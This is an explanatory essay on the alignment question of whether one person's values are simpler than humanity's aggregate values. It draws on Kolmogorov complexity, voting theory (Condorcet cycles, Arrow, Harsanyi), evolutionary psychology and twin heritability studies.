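# Is one person's value system simpler than humanity's aggregate values?

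## What the question asks and what "simpler" means

In AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence act as people want it to, the complexity-of-value thesis is the claim that human values have no short description, so anyone who writes a goal for a powerful AI in a few lines will leave out something people care about. The usual wording, "human values" or "our values", leaves open whose values those are. Each person's values may already be too intricate to write down, or they may be fairly simple, and the length may come from combining the values of billions of people who want different things. The answer affects whether an AI that serves one person has an easier target than an AI that serves everybody.

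### The thesis

*Complexity of value*, an entry by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, starts with a thought experiment in which a programmer has to write an AI that does the right things without looking at humans again or taking their advice once the code is finished. Yudkowsky claims that the AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. He summarizes this as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". "Non-meta" excludes goals that send the AI to find out what people want. In comments on the same text on Arbital, an alignment wiki, he gives two examples of "meta" solutions. One is an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguities. The other is coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. He had already presented the subject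 at an academic conference in 2011, in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

The intuition comes from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues against reducing the list to one value, for example by saying that freedom is good because it makes people happier. He considers an AI whose only goal is happiness. A weak one might give people a bit more freedom, since that helps a little, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Anyone who objects to that outcome values freedom separately from happiness.

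Frankena's list fits in a paragraph, but its entries are supposed to need long descriptions. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each time, the person has to add a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones. For instance, the person says that relationships should be real, and then the AI needs to know what a good relationship is. Yudkowsky treats this as an illustration and concedes that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what makes something valuable at all.

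LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, an older entry from an online forum where much of this debate took place, says more bluntly that a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. The wish to survive explains many human actions, but people also want things that survival does not explain. The entry accepts that someone could coherently hold that only some human values are morally relevant and that those few form a manageable set. Both entries add a related claim, fragility of value, that losing even a small part of the description of human values can ruin the result.

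If a short, correct goal existed, a developer could type it in. Otherwise, the developer has to get the AI to learn values from people, and the examples may not settle every detail. Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts, where the same two principles, preferring simpler hypotheses and preferring those that match the evidence, work for both finding fruit and predicting the motion of planets. He thinks values have no such core of general principles, so an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

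Developers already work as though nobody can write the goal down. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it. Companies therefore pay raters to compare pairs of AI answers, then use the results to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers. This practice only weakly supports the thesis, because a person can follow a short rule and still find it hard to put into words.

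Research on aligning AI with human values is also often unclear about whose values it means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 widely cited papers on the subject. It reports that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not identify a particular group whose values the AI should follow. It also reports that 53% treated values as static, but that figure is less reliable because annotators agreed only 51% of the time on that question, compared with 80% on whether a paper stated whose values it meant.

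In what follows, a person's value system is what that person cares about, together with how they trade those things off across situations.

### What counts as a short description

Here, "simple" means having a short description length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the description length of a thing x as the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. This is usually called Kolmogorov complexity and is written K(x). In an example from Hutter's *Algorithmic complexity*, the string 01010101010101010101010101010101 has the short description "16 repetitions of 01". The string 11001000011000011101111011101100 is just as long, but presumably the only way to describe it is to write it out.

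A value system is more like a rule than a string, since it takes in a situation and returns how much each option matters. For a rule, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the right output for every input, to any requested precision.

Comparing one person's values with those of many people also requires conditional description length, written K(x|y), which is the number of extra bits needed to describe x to someone who already has y. Suppose a grandmother's lasagne recipe and her granddaughter's each run to forty lines. For a cook who already has the grandmother's recipe, the granddaughter's can be described as "the same, with twice the garlic and no nutmeg". So K(granddaughter's recipe) is large, but K(granddaughter's recipe | grandmother's recipe) is small. Similarly, two people's value systems might each have a very long description and still differ by only a few lines.

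K depends on the programming language used. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce an object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. A gap in K between two value systems is therefore meaningful only if it is large.

A worse problem is that no program can compute K in general. If one could, a short program could search for the first number whose description length is at least m and print it. That program needs only about 2 log m bits plus a constant, so for large m it would describe the number in fewer than m bits, which is a contradiction. Any description that works shows that K is at most that description's length, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter one exists. All evidence about the description length of a person's values is therefore indirect.

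K also ignores running time. Yudkowsky considers a tiny program that finds human values by re-running evolutionary histories until a species like humanity turns up. Strictly speaking, that would be a short description, but he excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis concerns descriptions that people could reliably find and acceptably run.

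Yudkowsky's general argument for expecting a long description is that there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no short program. He puts the share of 1,000-byte strings that compress to 990 bytes at under one in 1,024. That limit is very loose, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, and the bound in Grünwald and Vitányi puts the share below one in 2^80. But the argument is about strings picked at random, and nobody's values came about that way. It gives a reason to distrust any particular one-line theory of value, but it doesn't establish how long the true description is.

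### Four readings of "humanity's aggregate values"

There are several ways to combine the values of many people. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as different things a language model might represent. For a question about length, four readings of "aggregate values" are worth distinguishing.

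The most literal reading of "humanity's aggregate values" is a full list of every person's value system, with nothing merged. A second reading is the average, a single value system that gives each thing the weight people give it on the whole. A third is a majority ranking, which puts one option above another when more people prefer it. The last is idealised agreement, meaning what people would settle on after learning more and thinking it over.

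The average and the majority ranking can differ. Suppose five housemates are choosing dinner. Three rank curry first, pasta second and salad third. The other two rank pasta first, salad second and curry third. Curry beats each of the other dishes by three votes to two, so it wins the majority ranking. But if each dish is scored by its average share of votes against the other two, curry gets 60%. Pasta gets 40% against curry and 100% against salad, an average of 70%, so pasta wins.

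AI developers face the same choice. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, the standard way of fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons ranks answers by the second method, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. This rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Many developers first clean the data by reducing each set of votes to its majority winner. The AI then learns a different aggregate, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

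The four readings need not have similar description lengths, so one person could be simpler than humanity on one reading and not on another. The full list keeps every detail about everyone. An average drops who holds which view, and a majority ranking also drops how strongly they hold it. Either could be shorter than the value system of some of the people it summarizes. Either might also match no one's values. *Justice After Identity* points out that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of people whose judgments rest on incompatible values.

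Idealised agreement differs from the others because its length depends on what people would come to think. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If they would, even a global dictator could have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. One person's considered values would then be much the same as humanity's, and neither would be much simpler. If people would not converge, there may be no idealised agreement to describe.

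### What varies inside one person

A single person's answers vary as well. Suppose a charity repeatedly asks a man what share of his pay he will give. He says 2% at twenty-five and 10% at fifty. He gives more when the appeal follows an earthquake. When asked the same question on a Tuesday and again that Thursday, he says 5% and then 6%. Throughout, he is torn because he also wants to save for his daughter's education. These four facts have different effects on how long a description of him must be.

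The first is lasting change, which psychologists who study mental performance separate from short-term fluctuation. *Dynamical systems analysis applied to working memory data* credits this distinction to Nesselroade. *Intra-Individual Variability from a Lifespan Perspective* divides variation further, into development over long periods, inconsistency from one trial to the next, and differences across tasks at a single time. A description of a person's changing values needs either a date or an account of how they change.

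His response to the earthquake is an example of values depending on the situation. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish a value trait, which is how important something is to a person in general, from a value state, which is how important it is to them during a particular act. Someone who prizes kindness does not act kindly on every occasion, but is quicker to notice occasions that call for it. In *Values, Psychology of*, Oyserman (2015) reports that values guide action when something brings them to mind, but not necessarily otherwise. This dependence on the situation is part of the value system. It makes a description of the system longer when the person follows many separate rules for separate situations, but only slightly longer when one general rule produces all the different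 responses.

The difference between Tuesday's answer and Thursday's is occasion noise, which is random variation in one person's answers to the same question. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote the book *Noise*, gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of performance reviews, where an evaluator may be in a better mood today than on other days. A description of the man's values can leave out this noise or summarize it with one number for its size.

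A person's values can also conflict with each other. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that an individual can hold values with opposing motivations, which makes it hard to assess how much each one matters. In the theory that Skimina and colleagues work from, people can care about opposing values but cannot promote both in a single act, so they act on them at different times. Someone who seems inconsistent over a week may therefore have stable values. A description of those values has to include how the person trades them off, which could be one simple ratio or a long set of exceptions.

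### Why variance is not complexity

Variability and complexity are different properties, so showing that people vary a lot does not show that they are complicated. If a man makes every decision by flipping a coin, his decisions vary as much as decisions can, but "he flips a fair coin" fully describes how he makes them. A legal code that no parliament has amended for fifty years produces the same result for the same case every time, yet it is a thousand pages long.

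One complication is that a record of the man's decisions is long. Ten thousand coin flips take about ten thousand bits to write down and can almost never be compressed much. Grünwald and Vitányi split such a description into two parts, the structure in the data and the leftover randomness. For coin flips, the structural part specifies little more than the string's length, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips, and the rest is noise. A value system belongs in the structural part, so a long record of erratic answers does not show that anyone's values are complex.

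The split is not always clean. Some sequences that look random turn out to have no short structural part. Whether something is noise can also depend on what one is describing. Sibony counts it as noise when judges give harsher sentences on hot days. A complete description of the judges' behaviour would include the effect of temperature, but a description of their values presumably would not, since few judges would say that heat should matter.

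The same caution applies to differences between people. If people differed only in how much they preferred freedom to security, they could disagree fiercely, but one number per person would still be enough to describe how their values differ.

### What evidence each reading needs

For the full list, the important quantity is how much description each additional person requires once the others are known. Surveys can show how far people differ, but a difference lengthens the list only if the rest of the list does not already predict it. The most direct test is to give a model general information about people and a few facts about one individual, then see how well it predicts that individual's other answers. Arguments about evolution and human nature bear on a separate question, which is how large the shared part is.

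For the average and the majority ranking, the evidence has to show whether opinions cluster around one centre or several, and whether majority preferences form a consistent order. They may not, since one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The evidence also has to show whether raters disagree because they want different things or because each rater is inconsistent, which requires having the same rater judge the same answers twice.

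Each kind of variation within one person needs its own study design. Researchers can detect lasting change by questioning the same people years apart, and dependence on the situation by asking people what matters to them as they go about their day. To measure occasion noise, they have to repeat an identical question too soon for real change to have occurred. To study conflict between values, they can make people give up some of one thing to get more of another, then test whether a single rule accounts for all of a person's choices.

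Idealised agreement is the hardest reading to study, because surveys record what people think now, not what they would think after a kind of reflection that few have had the chance to do. Evidence that people move closer together when they learn more and argue in good conditions would support this reading, while lasting disagreement under those conditions would count against it.

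## The mathematics of describing one person and describing everyone

Some comparisons between one person's values and humanity's follow from the definition of description length, whatever people value. The easiest case is comparing one person's value system with the full list of everyone's.

### Finding one person in the list

Suppose a program prints the value systems of all N living people in a fixed order. Anyone who has it can turn it into a program for one person by adding that person's position in the list and an instruction to print only that entry. The position is a whole number from 1 to N, which takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. So

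K(one person) ≤ K(full list) + log₂ N + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction and is the same for everyone. For eight billion people, log₂ N is just under 33. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) gives the general version: an object's rank in a set identifies it, so if a program can generate the set, the object costs at most the logarithm of the set's size plus a constant. However elaborate someone's values are, their description can therefore exceed that of the whole list by only about 33 bits plus c. Thirty-three bits is roughly four typed characters.

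Most people do need nearly all of those bits. If eight billion people all have different value systems, a counting argument in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* implies that more than half of those systems take at least 31 bits to specify, even for someone who already has the list. The exceptions are people who can be identified by a shorter description, such as the first person on the list.

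In other cases, a whole can be much simpler than its parts. Tegmark (1996) points out in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that a short program can generate all the numbers between 0 and 1 in order, although a typical one has endless patternless digits. Similarly, the set of all possible value systems has a very short description, because a few lines of code can print every finite text. But specifying a particular person's position in that set would take about as many bits as describing the person's value system. A list of humanity's value systems has only eight billion entries, so its description can be at most about 33 bits shorter than that of any one entry.

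### A shared core and what each person adds

How much longer the list is than one person depends on what people share. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves the rule for combining descriptions. Up to a small logarithmic term,

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y),

so the cheapest way to describe two things is to describe one and then whatever the other adds. Let the core be a description of what people's values have in common. One person then costs at most K(core) + K(person|core), and about that much if any single person's values reveal the core. The full list costs at most K(core) plus everybody's additions.

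The following figures are invented. They describe three populations of eight billion people and ignore the few bits that mark where each entry ends.

| Population | Core | Added for one person | One person alone | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits | 8 trillion bits (1 terabyte) |
| Mostly individual | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits | 8 quadrillion bits (1 petabyte) |
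| Sixteen types | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,001,000 bits | 32 billion bits (4 gigabytes) |

One person is equally complex in all three populations, so studying only that person would not reveal which population they came from. In the mostly shared population, 99.9% of any person's description also applies to everybody else. The list is still eight million times as long as one entry, because each of the eight billion people adds 1,000 bits. Even one unpredictable bit per person would add a gigabyte. On this reading, humanity is far more complex than a person unless people are almost identical, but mainly because there are so many people.

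In the population with sixteen types, each person differs from the core by 1,000 bits, as in the mostly shared population. But once the list has described the sixteen types, it needs only four bits to assign each person to one, so it is 250 times shorter. Each person lengthens a list only by the part of them that nobody else's entry predicts. Szabo's *Measuring Complexity* (1994) makes a similar point about cattle. A cow is about as intricate as a California condor, but it has far fewer unique bits because a billion other cows carry copies of its DNA patterns.

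The size of the core greatly affects how much information it takes to describe a newcomer. Once the core is known, the description takes 1,000 bits in the mostly shared population and a million in the mostly individual one. Which population is closer to real humans is an empirical question, and evolutionary arguments are relevant to it.

### Averages and the differences that cancel

Shen also shows that applying a fixed, computable rule to an object raises its description length by at most a constant, since a program for the object followed by the rule is a program for the result. The description of an average or a majority ranking is therefore at most a constant longer than that of the full list. Idealised agreement has a looser limit, because its program must also include the process of reflection and any facts people would learn during it. An aggregate could still be simpler or more complex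 than a single person's values.

A population model, meaning a rule for how common each value system is, can be much shorter than a description of a typical member. If people split evenly and independently on a million yes-or-no moral questions, stating that fact gives nearly the whole model, but specifying a typical person's answers takes about a million bits. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) defines a model's total information as its description length plus its entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to single out a member once the model is known. In this example, almost all of the total is entropy.

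Those answers look random across the population, but each may be one woman's lifelong conviction, and a description of her values has to include it.

Averaging across people shrinks their individual differences. Suppose each person gives privacy a weight on a 100-point scale, and that weight is a common value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have a standard deviation (typical size) of 10 points, the average of N people's weights typically differs from the common value by 10/√N points. That is 1 point for 100 people, 0.1 for 10,000 and about 0.0001 for eight billion.

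If everything people add to the core cancels like this, humanity's average is practically the core. In the mostly shared population, its description would be only 0.1% shorter than a description of one person's values. In the mostly individual population, it would be a thousand times shorter and would leave out nearly everything any person cares about.

Deviations that people share do not cancel so well. Suppose there are 100 equally large cultures, and each shifts all of its members' weights by the same amount, again typically 10 points. The average then combines only 100 independent shifts, so about 1 point remains however many people there are. In general, if r is the average correlation between two people's deviations, the typical size of what remains is

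10 × √(r + (1 − r)/N),

which approaches 10√r as N grows. Correlation makes the average longer, since large groups leave a mark on it. It makes the full list shorter, because one member of a culture helps to predict the others.

All this assumes a rounded average. If each person's weight is a 10-bit whole number, the sum of eight billion such weights can take 43 bits, so an exact average may need about four times as many bits as one person's weights. Most of the extra digits would reflect only who happens to be alive.

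An average can also be more complex than one person's values, even when its numbers are rounded. Suppose everyone in a country cares about exactly one of 1,000 known causes. Ten bits are enough to identify any one person's cause. The average spreads concern across many causes, so no citizen holds it. Describing it requires the share of the population that cares about each cause, which takes about 10,000 bits at ten bits per share.

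### Why a majority can be more complicated than its voters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) starts from an example by the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Three people rank three options:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has an ordinary ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so they can't be written as a ranking, only as a list of which option wins each pairing.

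*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proved that for any pattern of pairwise wins and losses, some group of voters with ordinary rankings produces it by majority vote. The construction uses two voters for each pair of options. To make A beat B, one voter ranks A first, B second, and then the remaining options in any order. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel and leave the other results unchanged.

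There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to rank ten options, so one person's ranking takes about 22 bits to describe. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the majority can prefer either option in each pair, so an arbitrary pattern of majority preferences takes 45 bits. With 100 options, a ranking takes about 525 bits and a majority pattern takes 4,950. Even when each person's preferences are orderly, the group's preferences can therefore take several times as many bits to describe as any one member's.

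A small electorate can produce any pattern of majority preferences between pairs of options. McGarvey's method needs 90 voters for ten options, but *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns with reducing the requirement for n options to n + 2 voters in 1959, and Erdős and Moser with a 1964 construction that needs only on the order of n/log n. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) found that five voters are enough for every pattern on up to twelve options. They checked roughly 900 million patterns on eleven options, together with every way of adding a twelfth. Five voters cannot produce every pattern on 22 options. A counting argument shows that five voters must eventually be too few, since five rankings of 100 options contain about 2,600 bits in total, and specifying any possible pattern on 100 options takes 4,950.

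Majority voting can also preserve differences that an average removes. In the population that splits evenly on a million questions, the average answer to each is almost exactly halfway between yes and no, so "undecided about everything" describes the averages well. A majority vote still produces a winner on each question, typically by tens of thousands of votes out of eight billion. The list of winners is close to a string of coin flips, so describing it takes about a million bits, as many as describing one person's answers.

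McGarvey's theorem concerns which majority preferences are possible, and real electorates may be far more orderly. Suppose the options are tax rates, and each voter has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. A result by Duncan Black, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, implies that the majority preferences of an odd number of such voters form an ordinary ranking. Recording that ranking for ten tax rates would take no more than 22 bits.

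### Adding up how strongly people care

Rankings leave out strength of preference, and Arrow's theorem shows that this limits much more than majority voting. With three or more options, no rule that relies only on people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces an ordering, whatever people prefer.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It gives nobody dictatorial power.
- It compares each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair.

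A rule that uses strengths of preference, and can compare them between people, has more room. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what such a rule must look like under certain assumptions. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, has preferences that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions on choices between gambles, and they allow a number, called a utility, to represent how good each outcome is. He also assumed a Pareto condition: roughly, if everybody finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the notation of Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*,

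w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_N u_N(x) + b,

where uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x to person i, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant. A program can compute this sum from the full list and the weights, so

K(weighted sum) ≤ K(full list) + K(weights) + c.

Specifying freely chosen weights for eight billion people, at ten bits each, would take ten gigabytes. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. With a varied enough population, the right weights can produce almost any group preference. They add axioms that determine the weights. Under these axioms, the group scales each person's utility so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results. The weights then follow from the list, so specifying them adds only a constant number of bits.

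They offer two versions of this rule, and an example from Pearce shows how much the versions differ. Option x gives four children 1,001 toys each, while a fifth child dies. Option y gives the four 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only the available options, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes conceivable options in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and y wins. The second version therefore requires information about options that aren't available.

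In one important case, the description of humanity's aggregate values is far shorter than the upper bound given by the full list of individual value systems. Suppose everyone's utility is a sum of the same fifty concerns in different proportions. One person's value system then consists of descriptions of the fifty concerns and fifty numbers. A weighted sum of eight billion such utilities is also a sum of those fifty concerns with fifty numbers, so to the same precision, its description is about as long as the description of one person's values.

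This depends on people trading things off in a simple additive way. Suppose instead that each person only cares whether a room is at or above some minimum temperature. One number describes each person, but the sum of their preferences is a curve that shows how many people each temperature satisfies. The curve could be smooth, with a short formula, or irregular enough to take many numbers to describe.

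Harsanyi's result also holds approximately under small departures from its assumptions. Nascimento allows the group to prefer an option that nobody finds better than the alternative, but only by at most a small amount ε. The group's utility then differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most ε/2. Leaving out this difference causes only a small error, but describing it exactly could still take a great many bits.

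### One person as a group of criteria

The same mathematics applies inside one person, with criteria in place of voters. Suppose someone compares three flats by rent, size and commute:

- Rent: A is best, then B, then C.
- Size: B is best, then C, then A.
- Commute: C is best, then A, then B.

If this person prefers whichever flat is better on more criteria, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) explained some experimental subjects' circular preferences this way. He argued that in many economic situations no utility function could even approximately represent people's preferences.

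McGarvey's theorem also applies within one person. Five voters can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences among up to twelve options, so five criteria can too. Describing one person's preferences among ten options might therefore take 45 bits rather than 22, the same range as for an electorate. A comparison that includes conflicts between people but assumes each person has a consistent ranking may make individuals look simpler than they are.

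Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause also treated a single decision-maker as divided in their 1986 essay *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. Goethe's Faust complains of having two souls in his breast, and the blogger Vienneau (2009) quotes Otto von Bismarck's reply that he himself had "a whole squabbling crowd", which carried on as in a republic. It isn't obvious what voting rule such a crowd would use. In a 2015 post, *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, Vienneau suggests trying voting procedures other than pairwise majority on models of multiple selves, though he questions how plausible the results would be.

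The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to a person's moral values. The theorem assumes a rule that can handle any combination of rankings, because voters might have had different preferences. Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. This is a good reason to doubt that Arrow's theorem applies, but it doesn't remove the cycle among the flats, which arises from one fixed set of rankings.

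A person can also avoid cycles by trading off criteria at fixed rates, such as £20 of monthly rent for each minute of commuting. This corresponds to Harsanyi's weighted sum, and three criteria need only three weights. Peitler and Schlag apply their own version to someone whose preferences conflict over time.

Circular preferences need not make a person complex, either. "Prefer the flat that wins on at least two of rent, size and commute" is a short rule. Given the rent, size and commute of 100 flats, it determines all 4,950 comparisons, however many cycles they contain. An arbitrary pattern of preferences among ten options takes 45 bits to describe, but the preferences of a person with a few simple criteria are not arbitrary.

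### How far the numbers can be trusted

Several of these figures are too small to be meaningful differences in K. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the constant by which K can differ between two programming languages comes from the length of a compiler that translates one into the other. A working compiler is much longer than 33 bits, so switching languages could change K by more than the 33-bit index. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that it matters most for short strings. The 22 and 45 bits for ten options are therefore best read as counts of possibilities. As the number of options grows, the gap between rankings and majority patterns eventually exceeds any fixed constant. With 10,000 options, a ranking takes about 118,000 bits and an arbitrary majority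 pattern about 50 million.

There is a harder limit on proving how long a description has to be. Shen presents Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a formal theory whose theorems are all true, such as standard arithmetic or set theory, can never prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds some fixed number of bits. Shen roughly estimates that for most natural choices this number is at most 100,000 bits, about as much as a few pages of text. A million coin tosses almost certainly produce a string more complex than that, but nobody could prove it of the particular string that came up.

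So even with a perfect record of someone's values, nobody could prove within such a theory that the shortest description of those values is longer than a few pages. Counting arguments avoid this obstacle because they apply to most members of a large set without identifying any particular one.

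## The evolutionary argument for a shared human nature

The strongest theoretical reason to think that real people resemble the mostly shared population comes from genetics. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides asked how there can be one human nature when almost everybody has a different set of genes. They answered that sexual reproduction forces people to share their complex mental machinery and lets them differ mainly in its settings.

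### Why complex machinery should be nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides argue that even tasks that can feel easy, such as avoiding poisonous food or cooperating with a neighbour, depend on many mental procedures that have to fit together. They attribute such mechanisms to natural selection because so many matching parts are unlikely to come together by chance. They also argue that each mechanism takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build, because no single gene could specify every step.

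In sexual reproduction, each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, which splits up sets of genes that worked together in the parent. If only some people carried the genes for a complex mechanism, most of their children would inherit some of its parts and lack others. The parts can depend on each other only if practically everyone has all of them.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. If a mechanism needs six genes, each independently present in 10% of people, only one person in a million has all six, so the genes bring almost no benefit and don't spread. He adds that evolution builds such mechanisms one gene at a time, and that a gene that helps only alongside another gains little advantage until the other is nearly universal. A commenter replied that "nearly universal" is too strong. If 20% of people have the first gene, selection for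 the second is five times weaker than if everyone had the first, but the second may still spread if it is harmless on its own.

People can still differ in degree. Stomachs, for example, share a design but vary in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that, similarly, everybody may have the same mechanism for aggression while some people are more easily provoked. They compare the effect of genetic differences to that of 10,000 microscopic lesions placed at random in otherwise identical brains.

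Sex is an exception, but everyone carries nearly all the genes for both male and female development, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between the two programs. A large, organised difference between two people can therefore take a single bit to describe.

### Many drives in every person

Complex machinery doesn't necessarily mean complex values. Human vision is complex and nearly universal, but describing what someone wants doesn't require describing how their eyes work. Yudkowsky connects the two in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why people don't simply want as many descendants as possible, given that this is all natural selection favours.

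Yudkowsky argues that early animal brains couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would lead to offspring the next summer. Evolution instead attached rewards to immediate things, such as the taste of fat, and over time added others for sex, allies, status and discovery. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these existing rewards. Replacing them all with a single desire to reproduce would have meant redesigning the whole system at once, which evolution can't do. The result is what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", and so people eat chocolate and use contraception even when this doesn't help them reproduce.

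Together, the two essays imply that each person's values are complicated and that most of the complication is common to everyone. One person's values would then be hardly simpler than humanity's average. But nobody has counted the drives that make up human values, and even a long list of drives could have a short description if each drive were simple.

Tooby and Cosmides's case for a large innate core also relies on the artificial intelligence research of their time, which they took to show that even simple tasks need a lot of built-in, specialised information. Neural networks have since learned to recognise objects and write fluent prose with little built-in information about either task, although they need far more examples than a child gets. Some of the complexity that Tooby and Cosmides attributed to genes might therefore come from learning.

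### What a compressed genome shows

For genomes, researchers have measured something close to K(person|reference), the extra description one person needs once a standard human is known. UC Irvine's *DNAzip*, the project page for Christley and colleagues' 2009 paper *Human genomes as email attachments*, describes a program that stores James Watson's genome as a list of differences from a reference genome. The reference is an 840-megabyte download, and the program also uses a 140-megabyte catalogue of known variations. With both available, Watson's differences take only about 4 megabytes. Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* describes another method that stores a genome in 2.5 megabytes.

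Compressing many people's genomes together takes even less space per person, because one person's differences help to predict another's, as in the invented population with sixteen types. Deorowicz, Danek and Niemiec (2015), in *GDC 2*, reduced 1,092 genomes from about 6.7 terabytes to about 700 megabytes, or 0.64 megabytes each.

Many genetic differences have no effect on behaviour, while a few letters of DNA can have a very large one, so we can't conclude from genetic similarity that people's values are also about 99.5% the same. The file also leaves out everything Watson learned. Its 4 megabytes are 32 million bits, roughly the length of the King James Bible in plain text. In the invented population whose values were mostly individual, each person added only a million bits to the core. Watson's file would leave room for differences 32 times as large, so we can't use the genome figures to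 tell which population is closer to the truth.

### Inherited differences in values

Even if genes only adjusted settings, they could still make people's values differ a good deal. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. This comparison gives an estimate of heritability, the share of the differences within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

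Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, gave questionnaires to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and to many of their parents. Respondents rated how similar they were to the people described, such as someone who wanted adventure or wanted to be in charge. On average across eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the variance, or 37% after correction for measurement error. Before correction, the genetic estimates ranged from zero for security to 47% for achievement. Environmental influences that family members didn't share accounted for 65%, or 50% after correction. Learning values from parents accounted for about 1%.

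Other studies find substantial genetic effects. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, reports significant estimates of these effects, ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes Australian research by Timothy Bates on two parts of utilitarian thinking. Heritability was 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for a greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate.

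The evidence is less settled for moral foundations theory, which traces moral behaviour to at least five basic traits. Zakharin and Bates (2022) found that two broad moral factors are heritable, but another team found little evidence that the foundations themselves are heritable. Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory, objected on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the other team's twin data had measurement problems that no later data could fix.

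None of these percentages measures how much of a value system people share. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has zero heritability, even though genes specify it. A value can also be heritable when the mechanism that produces it is identical in everyone. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a universal rule to be aggressive when aggression is likely to work. The rule would lead stronger people to fight more, and since strength is partly inherited, aggressiveness would be too.

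The percentages are also uncertain. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on a trait through culture in the same pattern as through genes, researchers can't tell the two apart without data on separated families, such as adoptive ones.

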